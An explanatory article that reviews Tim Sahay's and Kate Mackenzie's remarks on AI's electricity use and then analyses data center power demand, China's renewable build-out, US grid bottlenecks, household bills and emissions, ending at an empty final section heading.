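# Tim Sahay on AI data centers, electricity demand and climate

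## Who is Tim Sahay, and what has he said about AI's use of electricity?

Tim Sahay writes about energy, industry and rivalry between states. He and Kate Mackenzie, an adjunct fellow at Macquarie University in Sydney, write The Polycrisis, a monthly column on geopolitics and climate in the magazine Phenomenal World. ("Polycrisis" means several crises that arrive together and make one another worse.) The column began in October 2022. They also send out Polycrisis Dispatch, a shorter and more frequent email newsletter, and since spring 2026 they have hosted a podcast, also called The Polycrisis.

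AI is a side subject for Sahay. His known statements about AI's electricity use are one passage he wrote with Mackenzie, one short post, and a handful of quotations and links. They are part of a larger argument about which countries will run on electricity they generate domestically and which will keep selling and burning oil and gas.

According to an older, undated biography from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, Sahay organized the campaign against fossil fuel investments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while doing a PhD in physics there. It is not clear whether he finished the PhD. He later worked as a consultant on pollution in India and the energy transition in China, and advised congressional offices on trade and industrial policy. When the biography was written, he managed policy for the Green New Deal Network, an alliance of climate, labor and environmental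 justice groups, and was a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council.

He has probably left those two posts. When Sahay and Mackenzie appeared on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in *How China's Renewable Push Upends Geopolitics* (2025), the host, Paris Marx, introduced him as co-director of the Net Zero Industrial Policy Lab at Johns Hopkins University. By December 2025 the lab had published a tool that helps countries find their best opportunities in green industry, according to Polycrisis Dispatch's *Good enough?* (2025). Sahay had also just finished teaching a course at Wesleyan University.

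His readers include people with much larger audiences. In the New York Times, David Wallace-Wells recommended the column about six months after it started, according to the Jain Family Institute's *The Polycrisis in the New York Times*. According to Polycrisis Dispatch's *The next energy crunch, maybe* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze credited Sahay at the end of a lecture on electrostates and petrostates that he gave for the London Review of Books in October 2025.

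### Data centers, gigawatts and electrostates

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. AI needs data centers to train a model and then to run it every time somebody uses it. Companies that operate very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. In the US, they can build data centers faster than the electricity system around them can expand. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that there was "a real disconnect" between technology companies, which are famous for speed, and slower-moving utilities.

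People often confuse two common units, gigawatts and terawatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which something draws or supplies electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the total amount drawn or supplied over a period. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, over the 8,760 hours in a year.

Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that AI companies are now planning sites of up to 5 GW. A 5 GW site running at full power all year would use about 44 TWh. All US data centers together used 176 TWh in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Mural, Pherwani and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid*. They also cite the laboratory's forecast of 325 to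 580 TWh for 2028, which is equivalent to a steady load of 37 to 66 GW. That is a very wide range for anyone deciding how many power plants to build.

The conversion is less accurate for supply. A 1 GW solar farm reaches that output only in strong sun and produces nothing at night, so over a year it delivers a fraction of 8.76 TWh.

An electrostate is a state whose economic strength rests on electricity and electrical technology, and a petrostate is one whose strength rests on oil and gas. "Petrostate" usually refers to countries like Saudi Arabia, whose budgets depend on oil exports, but Sahay and Mackenzie use it more broadly. The notes to their interview on the podcast This Machine Kills use the US as the example of a petrostate and China as the example of an electrostate, and describe power moving from the first to the second. Sahay and Mackenzie also treat climate as secondary, calling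 the energy transition "a geopolitical story - not a climate one" in the description of their own podcast.

### The statements in order of date

AI's electricity use is not the announced subject of any Polycrisis column since January 2025, any dispatch from October 2024 to April 2026, or any of the podcast's first nine episodes. What there is, together with the places where one might have expected something, looks like this:

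- 7 July 2025, Polycrisis Dispatch's *Sputnik or steampunk*: a short passage on how the US and China power AI, partly in the authors' joint voice and partly in other people's.
- 28 August 2025, Tech Won't Save Us: an interview with both authors about China's green technology; data centers do not come up in the episode notes.
- 22 September 2025, Polycrisis Dispatch, "Many good things to read": the subtitle promises a "tipping point on energy in China, maybe the US?", with no reference to AI.
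- 21 October 2025, Polycrisis Dispatch's *China's 'all of the above'*: AI appears in a quotation about China's next five-year plan and in a link to Mark Gongloff's Bloomberg column on Texas giving water to oil, gas and AI.
- 16 December 2025, Bluesky: Sahay's own post on the US betting on AI and fossil fuels.
- 21 December 2025, Polycrisis Dispatch: a section headed "AI stuff", which reprints that post, followed by a recommendation of a paper on the data center bubble.
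- Spring 2026, This Machine Kills: an interview with both authors on oil, war and electrification; AI's power use is absent from the notes.
- 8 May 2026, Phenomenal World's *Dawn of the Electric World Order*: the fullest recent version of the authors' case for electrification, without a word on AI.
- 12 June 2026, Phenomenal World's *The Beijing Pivot*: AI appears once, in a list of industries that China's local governments encourage.
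- 10 July 2026, Phenomenal World's *Scorched Earth*: heat waves, strained grids and power prices, but no data centers.

### The passage of July 2025

The most direct statement on AI's electricity use came in a Dispatch the day after the column's essay on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. The Dispatch returns to the essay's idea of a "Sputnik moment", when a country discovers that a rival has pulled ahead in technology, as the US did when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Sahay and Mackenzie had named three Chinese examples: the AI model DeepSeek, the return of material from the far side of the moon, and the spread of Chinese electric cars. In the Dispatch, they complain that a Sputnik moment doesn't help a country that ignores it, and they describe a US that is cutting research money and giving up its progress in clean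 energy. They use AI's electricity demand as an example of this.

It begins by quoting Liam Denning, an energy columnist who described US energy policy as "steampunk", after the kind of science fiction in which steam engines never went out of date. Denning wrote that Republicans seem to imagine that 19th-century energy sources will secure American dominance in 21st-century fields like AI, and he expected the policy to "hamstring America's efforts". Sahay and Mackenzie plainly agree with him. They call the policy "incoherent" and the opposite of what the China analyst Kyle Chan calls "overlapping ecosystems", meaning industries that grow up together and support one another.

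The Dispatch then turns to China, again citing other people. The magazine ChinaFile had asked half a dozen specialists, including Lizzie C. Lee, to name the next Sputnik moment. The Dispatch paraphrases her as talking about China deploying small modular nuclear reactors, which are compact and designed for series production, specifically to power AI. It gives no reactor's name, size or date.

A body that the authors call China's Grid Energy Research Institute expected the country to install a record 500 GW of renewables in 2025 "to meet growing demands of AI". The stated motive is shakier than the figure. Even if the new plants averaged only a seventh of their rated power, they would produce more than 600 TWh a year, over three times what every data center in the US used in 2023, so AI can hardly be the whole reason for building them. It is impossible to tell from one sentence whether the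 institute put it that strongly or the paraphrase shortened a longer list of reasons.

Only the last part is the authors' own report of a fact. They write, without attributing the claim to anyone, that US aluminium smelters "are in a losing battle with tech companies" for contracts to buy power. This is also the only part of the passage in which anyone loses electricity to AI.

Sahay and Mackenzie connect the smelters to the reactors and the renewables only with the word "meanwhile". They seem to be contrasting China, which adds electricity supply as AI's demand grows, with the US, where AI outbids existing industries. They don't explain the mechanism.

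It is unclear how much of this is Sahay's, because the issue is unsigned and switches between "we" and "I" ("one of the most interesting things I read in writing this piece"). The division of labor also changes from week to week. Sahay wrote most of the Polycrisis Dispatch for 22 November 2024, in Rio de Janeiro during the G20 summit, and Mackenzie wrote most of the issue a week later. The sentence about smelters and the verdict of incoherence are therefore best treated as joint statements. The rest comes from Denning, Lee and the institute, whom Sahay and Mackenzie quote with evident approval.

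### What Sahay has said in his own name

The only statement that is certainly Sahay's alone is a Bluesky post from 16 December 2025. He posts there as "Albert Pinto"; Polycrisis Dispatch's *The era of real energy security has arrived* (2026) presents a post from that account as part of "Tim's Bluesky thread". He was responding to a TechCrunch report that Ford was starting a business in battery storage for data centers and the grid. He noted that Ford was writing off nearly $20 billion in losses on electric vehicle and battery factories and turning to batteries for AI instead. He wrote that this was why he says Trump's US "is crushing green industry" and going all in on AI and fossil fuels. The phrasing suggests he had been expressing this view for some time.

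Ford is an awkward example of a green industry in retreat. It is giving up on electric cars but keeping the batteries, because data centers want them. The post is also about what the US has chosen to back. It contains no claim about how much electricity AI uses or how much carbon dioxide results.

The Dispatch reprinted the post five days later and introduced it with a new remark that China is pressing on with green power and the US is committing itself further to oil, gas and coal, but both countries are "very into AI". This claim is weaker than the prediction borrowed from Denning in July, that old fuels would hold American AI back. The December newsletter does not repeat that prediction.

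The same issue recommends "Bubble or Nothing", a paper by Advait Arun for the Center for Public Enterprise on the financial risks of the data center boom and what governments could do to limit the damage. Arun is a friend of the newsletter and an occasional contributor. The Dispatch itself calls the bursting of the bubble "very plausible". This conflicts a little with the rest, since a bust would remove some of technology companies' demand for the electricity they are supposed to be fighting smelters for.

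Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a long critique of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is easy to credit to Sahay by mistake. It appeared in the same magazine as the column, covers US-China rivalry, and attacks "grand speculative investments at the cost of climate sustainability". But it lacks the label "The Polycrisis" that the column's essays carry and is missing from the column's own list, so nothing in it counts as evidence of his views.

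The statements above do not cover most of what people dispute about data centers. Neither Sahay nor Mackenzie estimates how much electricity data centers use, or how much they add to household bills or emissions. They also do not assess the load forecasts, the estimates of future demand on which utilities base their building plans, or discuss technology companies' climate targets and long-term contracts for clean power. They may have said more in the interviews themselves, since both shows are mainly about technology and a conversation covers more than its notes.

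Since then, Sahay and Mackenzie have come closest to discussing AI's use of electricity in print in *Scorched Earth*. It describes the American grid starting to buckle in the heat of summer 2026, with wholesale spot prices up by more than half in the Midwest, doubling in New York City and rising 240 percent in New England. It covers the weather and who can afford to keep cool, but does not mention the data centers that draw on the same grid.

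## Does a country's electricity supply decide where AI is built?

Sahay and Mackenzie have never laid out an argument about AI and electricity step by step. What follows is a reconstruction from the July 2025 Dispatch, Sahay's post that December and the pair's longer essays:

1. AI needs a great deal of new electricity.
2. China is adding power plants, and factories that make electrical equipment, faster than the US is.
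3. US policy has turned back toward fossil fuels.
4. The US is therefore weakening its own AI effort.

They often state the claims about China's building and US policy outright. They assume that AI needs electricity but never say how much. The conclusion is Liam Denning's. They quoted it with approval, but Sahay's own post doesn't go that far.

Even if the claims about AI, China and US policy are all true, the conclusion depends on two more assumptions that neither author argues for. The first is that electricity is what limits AI. If a country runs out of chips or money first, more power plants won't help it much. The second is that a government that favors fossil fuels will get less electricity, or get it later. That isn't obvious, since a data center runs just as well on gas as on solar power.

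### Why China electrified

The remarks about AI draw on a broader argument that China electrified to secure its energy supply and build up its industries, and that lower emissions were a side effect. Sahay and Mackenzie wrote in Phenomenal World in May 2026 that China's electrification was "never primarily a climate story". They say the 2003 Iraq War made Beijing fear its dependence on imported oil, so it built a clean industrial base at home to reduce its need for foreign fuel, and then sold the equipment abroad.

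In *Manufacturing Chimerica*, an episode of Mackenzie and Sahay's podcast, two guests give somewhat different reasons for China's investment in clean technology. The China scholar Jessica Chen Weiss mentions energy security, but also that Chinese companies had never managed to compete in combustion-engine cars, so the country invested early in whatever would come next. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, puts more weight on the 2008 financial crisis. China had been making solar panels and wind turbines to sell to rich countries, and when those customers stopped buying, the government began installing the equipment at home to avoid mass unemployment. Smog and the fear of an American blockade of the Malacca Strait, on China's oil route, were background factors.

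Werner's version gives a grand plan a smaller role. Mackenzie concluded from it that China had become an "accidental" sponsor of clean energy around the world, and Sahay disagreed with her on air. His lab had counted more than 450 green factories in 54 countries, a $200 billion investment by Chinese companies. Mackenzie replied that many were still under construction and that no government program coordinated them. Sahay's numbers are good evidence of what Chinese companies want now, but little evidence of what Beijing intended twenty years ago.

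The three "Sputnik moments" are part of the same thesis. In Phenomenal World's *BRICS in 2025* (2025), Sahay and Mackenzie describe two models of energy and influence competing worldwide, one based on fossil fuels and the other on green technology. Of the three moments, only the spread of Chinese electric cars has much to do with electrification. DeepSeek fits the thesis poorly because they admire it for being "phenomenally efficient", and a company that gets more out of each chip needs less electricity for the same result. If anything, DeepSeek suggests that a country can make progress in AI without leading in electricity supply.

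The essay also uses Adam Tooze's phrase "second China shock" to describe a period in which Western companies try to join Chinese supply chains. Tooze later credited Sahay, which suggests that they influenced each other.

The contrast between the two kinds of state leaves out coal. The journalist Vijay Vaitheeswaran told the podcast Climate One that China electrified for energy security, and that treating electrification as a stand-in for climate policy can be misleading when China is still building coal plants. Coal supplies about 60 percent of China's electricity, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025). AI data centers need power at every hour, and coal is part of the reason China can promise it.

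### What were the 500 GW for?

The July Dispatch said China was installing 500 GW of renewables to meet AI's demand. That figure is a forecast that came from the State Grid Energy Research Institute, the research arm of China's largest grid operator, three days before the Dispatch went out. The Dispatch's wording closely resembles that of Li's South China Morning Post article, *China to power grid with record renewable energy as AI spurs demand*, which linked the new capacity to computing centers.

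Other reporters read the same forecast differently. A Bloomberg story, Energy Connects' *China’s Main Grid Sees Renewables Trimming Chance of Blackouts* (2025), said the new plants would help meet rebounding electricity use and hot-weather spikes in demand. TaiyangNews' *China Forecasts 380 GW New Solar PV Installations In 2025* (2025) cited both data centers and cooling. AI was one of several reasons, but the Dispatch's version of the claim included only AI.

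If 500 GW of plants ran at full power all year, they would produce 4,380 TWh. Wind and solar plants in China average perhaps 15 to 20 percent of full power, so 500 GW of them would produce between 660 and 880 TWh. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 percent in a year, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. A single year of Chinese construction would therefore supply at least one and a half times what all data centers used in 2024, and AI is only part of what data centers do.

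The assumption about average output is consistent with China's figures. The State Council of China (2026) reported that the country had 1,840 GW of wind and solar at the end of 2025, and that these plants produced 22 percent of its electricity that year. China generates a little over 10,000 TWh a year, so the plants ran at about 16 percent of full power on average, after allowing for those that opened partway through the year.

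China's wind and solar additions in 2025 fell short of the forecast but still set a record. The country installed 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, 434 GW in all, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Additions from all sources totaled 543 GW, and coal and gas capacity also surged, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026).

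At the same 15 to 20 percent, the new wind and solar plants should produce 570 to 760 TWh a year. China's data centers use far less. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts their use at 1.2 percent of national demand in 2025, or about 120 TWh. Nobody knows the exact figure, and the estimates Yuan collected for 2025 range from roughly 100 to 200 TWh. Even 200 TWh is only about a third of what the new plants should produce.

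China's electricity goes mostly to factories, buildings, heating and transport. Yuan cites an IEA estimate that data centers accounted for 3 percent of the country's new demand since 2022. Factories used 300 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023. In Jiangsu province, companies that make computers, communications equipment and electronics used over 50 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global. That is more than a third of what all of China's data centers used. Solar output rose by 170 TWh in the first half of 2025, enough to cover the whole increase in national demand, according to Carbon Brief's *Record solar growth keeps China’s CO2 falling in first half of 2025*.

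AI's share of China's electricity demand will probably grow. Selvaraju and colleagues expect data centers to be the country's fastest-growing source of demand and to use 289 TWh by 2030, though that would still be only 2.3 percent of the total.

### Power against chips

The claim that China builds faster is right, whether or not AI is the reason. Americans used a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, and the US government's forecasters expected another 53 TWh in 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Zheng (2025) reported that the Chinese institute expected China's demand to rise 5 percent in 2025, to 10,300 TWh. That increase of about 490 TWh is about nine times the one forecast for the US in 2026.

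Total electricity supply does not decide which country leads in AI. China's grid is more than twice the size of the US grid, but in early December 2026 the strongest public models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated that month that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The US also runs more data centers than China. By the IEA estimate that Yuan cites, China used 25 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2024, second to the US.

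A shortage of advanced chips explains much of this. Chinese AI companies can't get enough of them because the US restricts their sale to China, including the sale of chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Cheap electricity helps a little, because a company can run more chips that are older and less efficient. China doesn't seem to lack data centers or the power to run them. Selvaraju and colleagues report that in 2024 the government set a target of using at least 60 percent of the country's data center capacity, which suggests that a good deal of it was idle.

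In the US, a shortage of power is delaying data centers. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 21 large AI data centers under construction there and reports that slow grid connections are pushing some developers to build their own gas plants. In March 2026 Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, judged that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open on time. It based this on construction data and permits as well as grid connections. Developers also canceled at least 20 proposed US data centers amid local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to Heatmap (2026).

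These delays only partly support Denning. American developers were waiting years for grid connections before Trump returned to office, so his energy policy can't be the main cause. It may well lengthen the wait, since Sahay and Mackenzie report that developers are canceling renewable projects all over the country. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is also in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Money could run short too. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend 75 percent more in 2026, which is more than they can pay for without outside investors. If chips become plentiful and investors keep paying, electricity could become the main constraint in the US, and Denning's prediction would be much more plausible.

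US dependence on China for rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons, may matter more than the number of US power plants. In "The Beijing Pivot", their June 2026 essay for Phenomenal World, Sahay and Mackenzie argue that the US can't defend itself against China's dominance in these metals. When China restricted exports of half a dozen minerals in 2025, American defense, aerospace, technology and energy companies quickly ran short. Replacing these supplies takes years of training and construction. "You can print money but you can't print molecules," they write. They conclude that the faction in Washington that wanted to cut ties with China has lost.

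They don't connect this to data centers, but the IEA does. An AI data center's electricity use can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators need batteries and advanced power electronics to smooth it out. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably China, and trade restrictions have already affected both the minerals and the batteries. This dependence is a stronger argument for the electrostate than the one about AI and renewables, because the US can burn its own gas but can't quickly produce these materials itself. But the dependence is mutual. Weiss told Sahay that China developed its mineral controls partly to push back against American controls on chips.

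### Where the large sites go

Electricity has a clearer effect on where companies build within a country. A data center that serves users in real time should be fairly close to them, but one that trains a model or stores backups can be far away, so its owner is freer to look for cheap power and land.

Since 2022, a Chinese national program called "east data west computing" has encouraged companies to build data centers in the west, near large solar and wind farms, and send less urgent work there. Companies including Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 GW of projects in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. One computing base there has its own connection to 200 MW of wind, 100 MW of solar and a battery. New data centers in the program's eight hubs must get at least 80 percent of their power from renewables, though operators can meet much of this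 requirement by buying certificates.

Most Chinese data centers are still in the east, where the customers are and where coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity. As REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) describes, ultra-high-voltage lines carry power from the west to the eastern cities, so a company doesn't always have to move its computers to the wind farms to use their power.

Northern Virginia became the world's largest cluster of data centers because of its fiber-optic networks, nearby customers and tax breaks, as well as its power. Some of the biggest AI projects have gone to places with more land and energy. OpenAI's first Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas, where wind and gas are plentiful. Power helps explain why the campus is in Abilene rather than Virginia, but not why it is in the US, where OpenAI has its investors, its engineers and easy access to chips.

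Building AI in the Gulf has depended on US policy as well as energy. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of its first users. The Emirates already had decades of cheap energy and plenty of capital, but they needed Washington's permission to import large numbers of advanced American chips. The announcement came when the Trump administration was ready to grant it. The region's cheap energy also comes with a security risk. The IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones, and that the war in the Middle East could change where companies choose to build.

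The best evidence for electricity as a hard limit comes from Ireland and Singapore, two small, rich countries. Ireland has low corporate taxes and the European headquarters of several technology companies, and data centers use more than a fifth of its electricity. Its grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s because it couldn't guarantee enough power. In December 2025 the regulator began to allow new connections for companies that provide their own generation or storage. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 because of their use of power and land, then began to allow a limited number in 2022. Neither country lacked capital or access to chips. Developers in the US and China can move a project to another region when one grid is full, but Singapore has no other region, and many projects went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, instead.

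## What does AI's demand for power do to other users and to climate targets?

When a grid is short of power, a new data center may have to wait, as in Ireland, or it may get electricity that another customer wanted. Sahay and Mackenzie's only example of customers losing out is American aluminium smelters, which they said in Polycrisis Dispatch were losing power contracts to technology companies. They gave no figures, but a short calculation shows why a smelter would lose.

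A smelter makes aluminium by running a strong current through alumina, the metal's oxide. Each tonne of aluminium takes about 14.5 MWh. At $40 per MWh, that power costs $580. At $100, a price technology companies can afford, it costs $1,450. Aluminium sold for about $2,600 a tonne in London in mid-2025, so electricity would rise from 22 percent of the metal's value to 56 percent, before the smelter had paid for alumina or wages. American producers earned more than the London price because Trump had just doubled the tariff on imported aluminium to 50 percent. But a smelter needs a power contract for ten or twenty years, and nobody can count on the tariff lasting that long.

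A data center can absorb the same increase. Power for a 1 GW data center would cost about $526 million more a year at $100 per megawatt-hour than at $40. But the building and its chips cost roughly $40 billion, so if the owner writes that off over five years, the more expensive power adds only about 6 percent to annual costs. Developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

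The closest thing to a documented case of data centers displacing another power user is Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. It could make about 250,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 410 MW of steady power, as much as a large data center. Century shut it in 2022 because of high power prices, months before ChatGPT came out, so AI didn't cause the closure. In early 2026, Century sold the site to TeraWulf, a data center developer. The sale gave TeraWulf the site's grid connection and ended any realistic chance of the smelter reopening.

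The company is expanding elsewhere. In 2025 it decided to restart idle production at Mt. Holly, South Carolina, after extending its power contract there to 2031. The US had more than 30 smelters in 1980 and four in operation by 2025, so most of the decline happened long before AI. Sahay and Mackenzie are right that smelters are badly placed to bid against technology companies, but their phrase "losing battle" overstates AI's part in the industry's troubles.

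### Who pays if the data center never arrives?

Other customers can also lose money on a data center that nobody builds. Suppose a developer asks a utility for 100 MW in 2030. The utility puts the request in a queue, studies how the new load would affect its grid, and may add it to its load forecast. It then uses the forecast to justify new power plants and lines. If state regulators approve them, the utility recovers the cost, plus a profit, through its customers' bills over several decades.

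Utilities have to commit to new plants and lines early. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Developers can cancel a project much faster. Some apply to several utilities at once and keep only the best offer, so the same data center can appear in several queues.

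When AEP Ohio imposed stricter terms on data centers in 2025, its queue shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. Under the new "take-or-pay" contract, a data center has to pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, so the developer bears most of the risk of a bad forecast. Utilities are also asking developers for more money upfront, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

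The classic warning comes from the Pacific Northwest, where electricity demand had grown by 7 percent a year for two decades and forecasters assumed it would keep doubling every ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System started building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecasts, and in 1983 the agency announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion in bonds. It finished only one of the plants, and some households in the region are still paying for the others.

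Current forecasts are uncertain enough to allow a similar mistake. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69 percent more growth than it projected a year earlier. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works on electricity, gives a range for data center growth in which the high estimate is more than twice the low one.

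### Have data centers raised household bills?

Data centers have almost certainly raised other users' electricity bills in some places. PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C. and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. Expected demand from data centers was a major reason. Because PJM buys enough capacity to meet forecast demand, households can end up paying for capacity to serve data centers that haven't been built yet.

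Average electricity prices over the 12 months to April 2026 were 21 percent higher than a year earlier in New Jersey and 25 percent higher in Washington, D.C., according to Heatmap's *U.S. Electricity Prices Keep Rising*. The national increase was 6.5 percent, similar to the increases in most of the previous five years. That makes it hard to blame AI for rising bills across the country, although it could be one of several causes.

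Two national studies seem to disagree about how data centers affect electricity prices. *The Acid Age*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, cites EPRI's finding that data centers put downward pressure on average electricity prices through 2024, but warns that this may not last if demand outpaces supply. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) modeled power plants hour by hour and found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average, and by much more in the regions where they cluster.

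Both can be right, because a household pays for more than wholesale power. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, of which 6 cents pays for wholesale power and 9 cents for the grid and other fixed costs. If data centers raise wholesale prices by 5 percent, they add 0.3 cents. If they also raise total sales by 5 percent without requiring new lines, the fixed costs fall to about 8.6 cents per kWh, and the household pays slightly less overall. Once the spare capacity runs out and the utility has to build more, the household can end up paying more. EPRI's result only covers the period through 2024, before the high PJM auction prices reached household bills.

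Sahay and Mackenzie have written about energy bills in connection with the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), the US clean energy law of 2022, but not in connection with data centers. In May 2025, just after the House of Representatives voted to repeal most of the law's subsidies, Mackenzie wrote in Polycrisis Dispatch's *Around and without the US* (2025) that the REPEAT Project, an energy modeling group, projected that the House bill would raise the average household's energy costs by $100 to $160 a year.

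She doubted that this would necessarily hurt Republicans. She wrote that higher living costs don't "predictably" lose votes, because politicians can blame many things for energy bills. The issue also reprinted posts by Sahay on why the IRA hadn't won enough political support to survive. He cited the argument that material benefits need unions and community groups to give them political meaning, and suggested that tax cuts for the rich united Republicans more than anything else.

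The final law, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, was somewhat milder than the House bill, so the $100 to $160 figure doesn't apply to it exactly. Wind and solar developers could still claim the main tax credits if they began construction within a year or finished by the end of 2027. The House had wanted to give them only 60 days to begin. Nuclear plants and grid batteries kept their credits into the 2030s, subject to new limits on Chinese involvement. The credits for electric cars ended in September 2025, and those for home solar panels and heat pumps expired at the end of that year.

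Mackenzie's warning about blame has held up well. Semafor's *The global race for electrons is just beginning* lists data centers, wind farms, old coal plants and carbon regulation among the rival explanations for high bills. Heatmap reported that the share of voters strongly opposed to new data centers grew by half within a few months in early 2026. Democrats did win a large majority in Congress that November, but the result alone can't show how many voters were thinking about electricity, or whether they blamed the repeal for its price.

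### Two of Meta's power deals

Meta has made one of the largest gas deals and one of the largest nuclear deals of the AI boom. The gas deal is for Hyperion, a data center in northeastern Louisiana that could use as much energy as Connecticut. The local utility, Entergy, is building three gas plants to serve it, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW. State regulators approved the plants in August 2025, and Entergy plans to open the first two in late 2028 and the third in 2029.

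Meta's contract runs for 15 years, but a gas plant can operate for 30 or more. A take-or-pay clause protects other customers only while the contract lasts. If Meta leaves when it ends and Entergy can't find another large customer, households and businesses in Louisiana could have to pay the plant's remaining costs.

In June 2025, Meta signed a 20-year contract with Constellation for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, about 1.1 GW. The contract starts in June 2027, when a state subsidy for the plant runs out. Clinton will keep supplying the local grid, and Meta can count the plant's clean power against its own electricity use. The plant already produces almost all of that power, and a planned upgrade will add only 30 MW. The deal may still help the climate, because Clinton nearly closed in 2017 for lack of money and gas would probably have replaced much of its output. But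 Meta's new demand in Louisiana is leading to new gas plants there.

### Why companies build their own gas plants

Other developers build their own power plants instead of waiting for a utility. Morstyn and colleagues report that data centers in Virginia can take four to seven years to get a grid connection. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 112 days, with 15 gas turbines supplying 150 MW at a site that had only an 8 MW grid connection. Stargate, the venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, planned to link a dozen small turbines at its Texas campus, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Urgent Need for Power Spurs Return of Dirtier Gas Turbines* (2025). On-site plants do help other electricity users in one way, since the developer bears the risk if demand falls short.

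These small single-cycle turbines are inefficient because they waste the heat in their exhaust. Most utilities prefer combined-cycle plants, which use that heat to drive a second turbine with steam. Combined-cycle plants emit 320 to 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, and gas engines, another quick option, emit 400 to 600. The US grid averaged 384 grams in 2024.

The shortage of gas turbines pushes developers who are in a hurry toward gas engines, which are dirtier. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and estimates of the wait for a large one range from three to seven years. A gas engine takes one or two years. The IEA calculates that developers of on-site plants have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than a data center needs, because its demand swings sharply and it can't tolerate an outage.

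At that scale, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster than waiting for the grid. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects the IEA tracks by satellite. It still expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the US.

### How much do data centers add to emissions?

The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025 and around 3 percent of the world's electricity. In its 2025 analysis, coal supplied about 30 percent of their power, and the IEA expected the shares of gas and renewables to grow. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They have also made conditional agreements with small nuclear reactor projects totaling 45 GW, up from 25 GW at the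 end of 2024, but few of those reactors are under construction.

In 2025 the IEA expected data center emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later it raised the 2035 figure to about 350 million, most likely because it now expects dirtier power, since its central projection for electricity demand had barely changed. Even 350 million tonnes would be only about 2 percent of emissions from the world's power plants in 2035, and less than 1 percent of the carbon dioxide the world emitted in 2024.

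The effect on the companies' own climate targets is much larger. Google, which aims for net zero emissions by 2030, reported that its emissions rose 51 percent between 2019 and 2024. Contracts for clean power improve a company's emissions accounts more than they clean up the grid at any given hour, because a company can buy as much solar power in a year as it uses and still run on gas every night.

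Some utilities are also keeping old plants open. Kunkel notes in *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* that Southern Company, which serves much of the Southeast, plans to delay retiring 8.2 GW of coal plants. She argues that even renewable-powered data centers slow the energy transition, because the same wind and solar farms could have replaced fossil fuels elsewhere. This is true wherever equipment and grid connections are scarce, but less true where a technology company pays for a plant that nobody else would have built.

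### Is American gas an exception?

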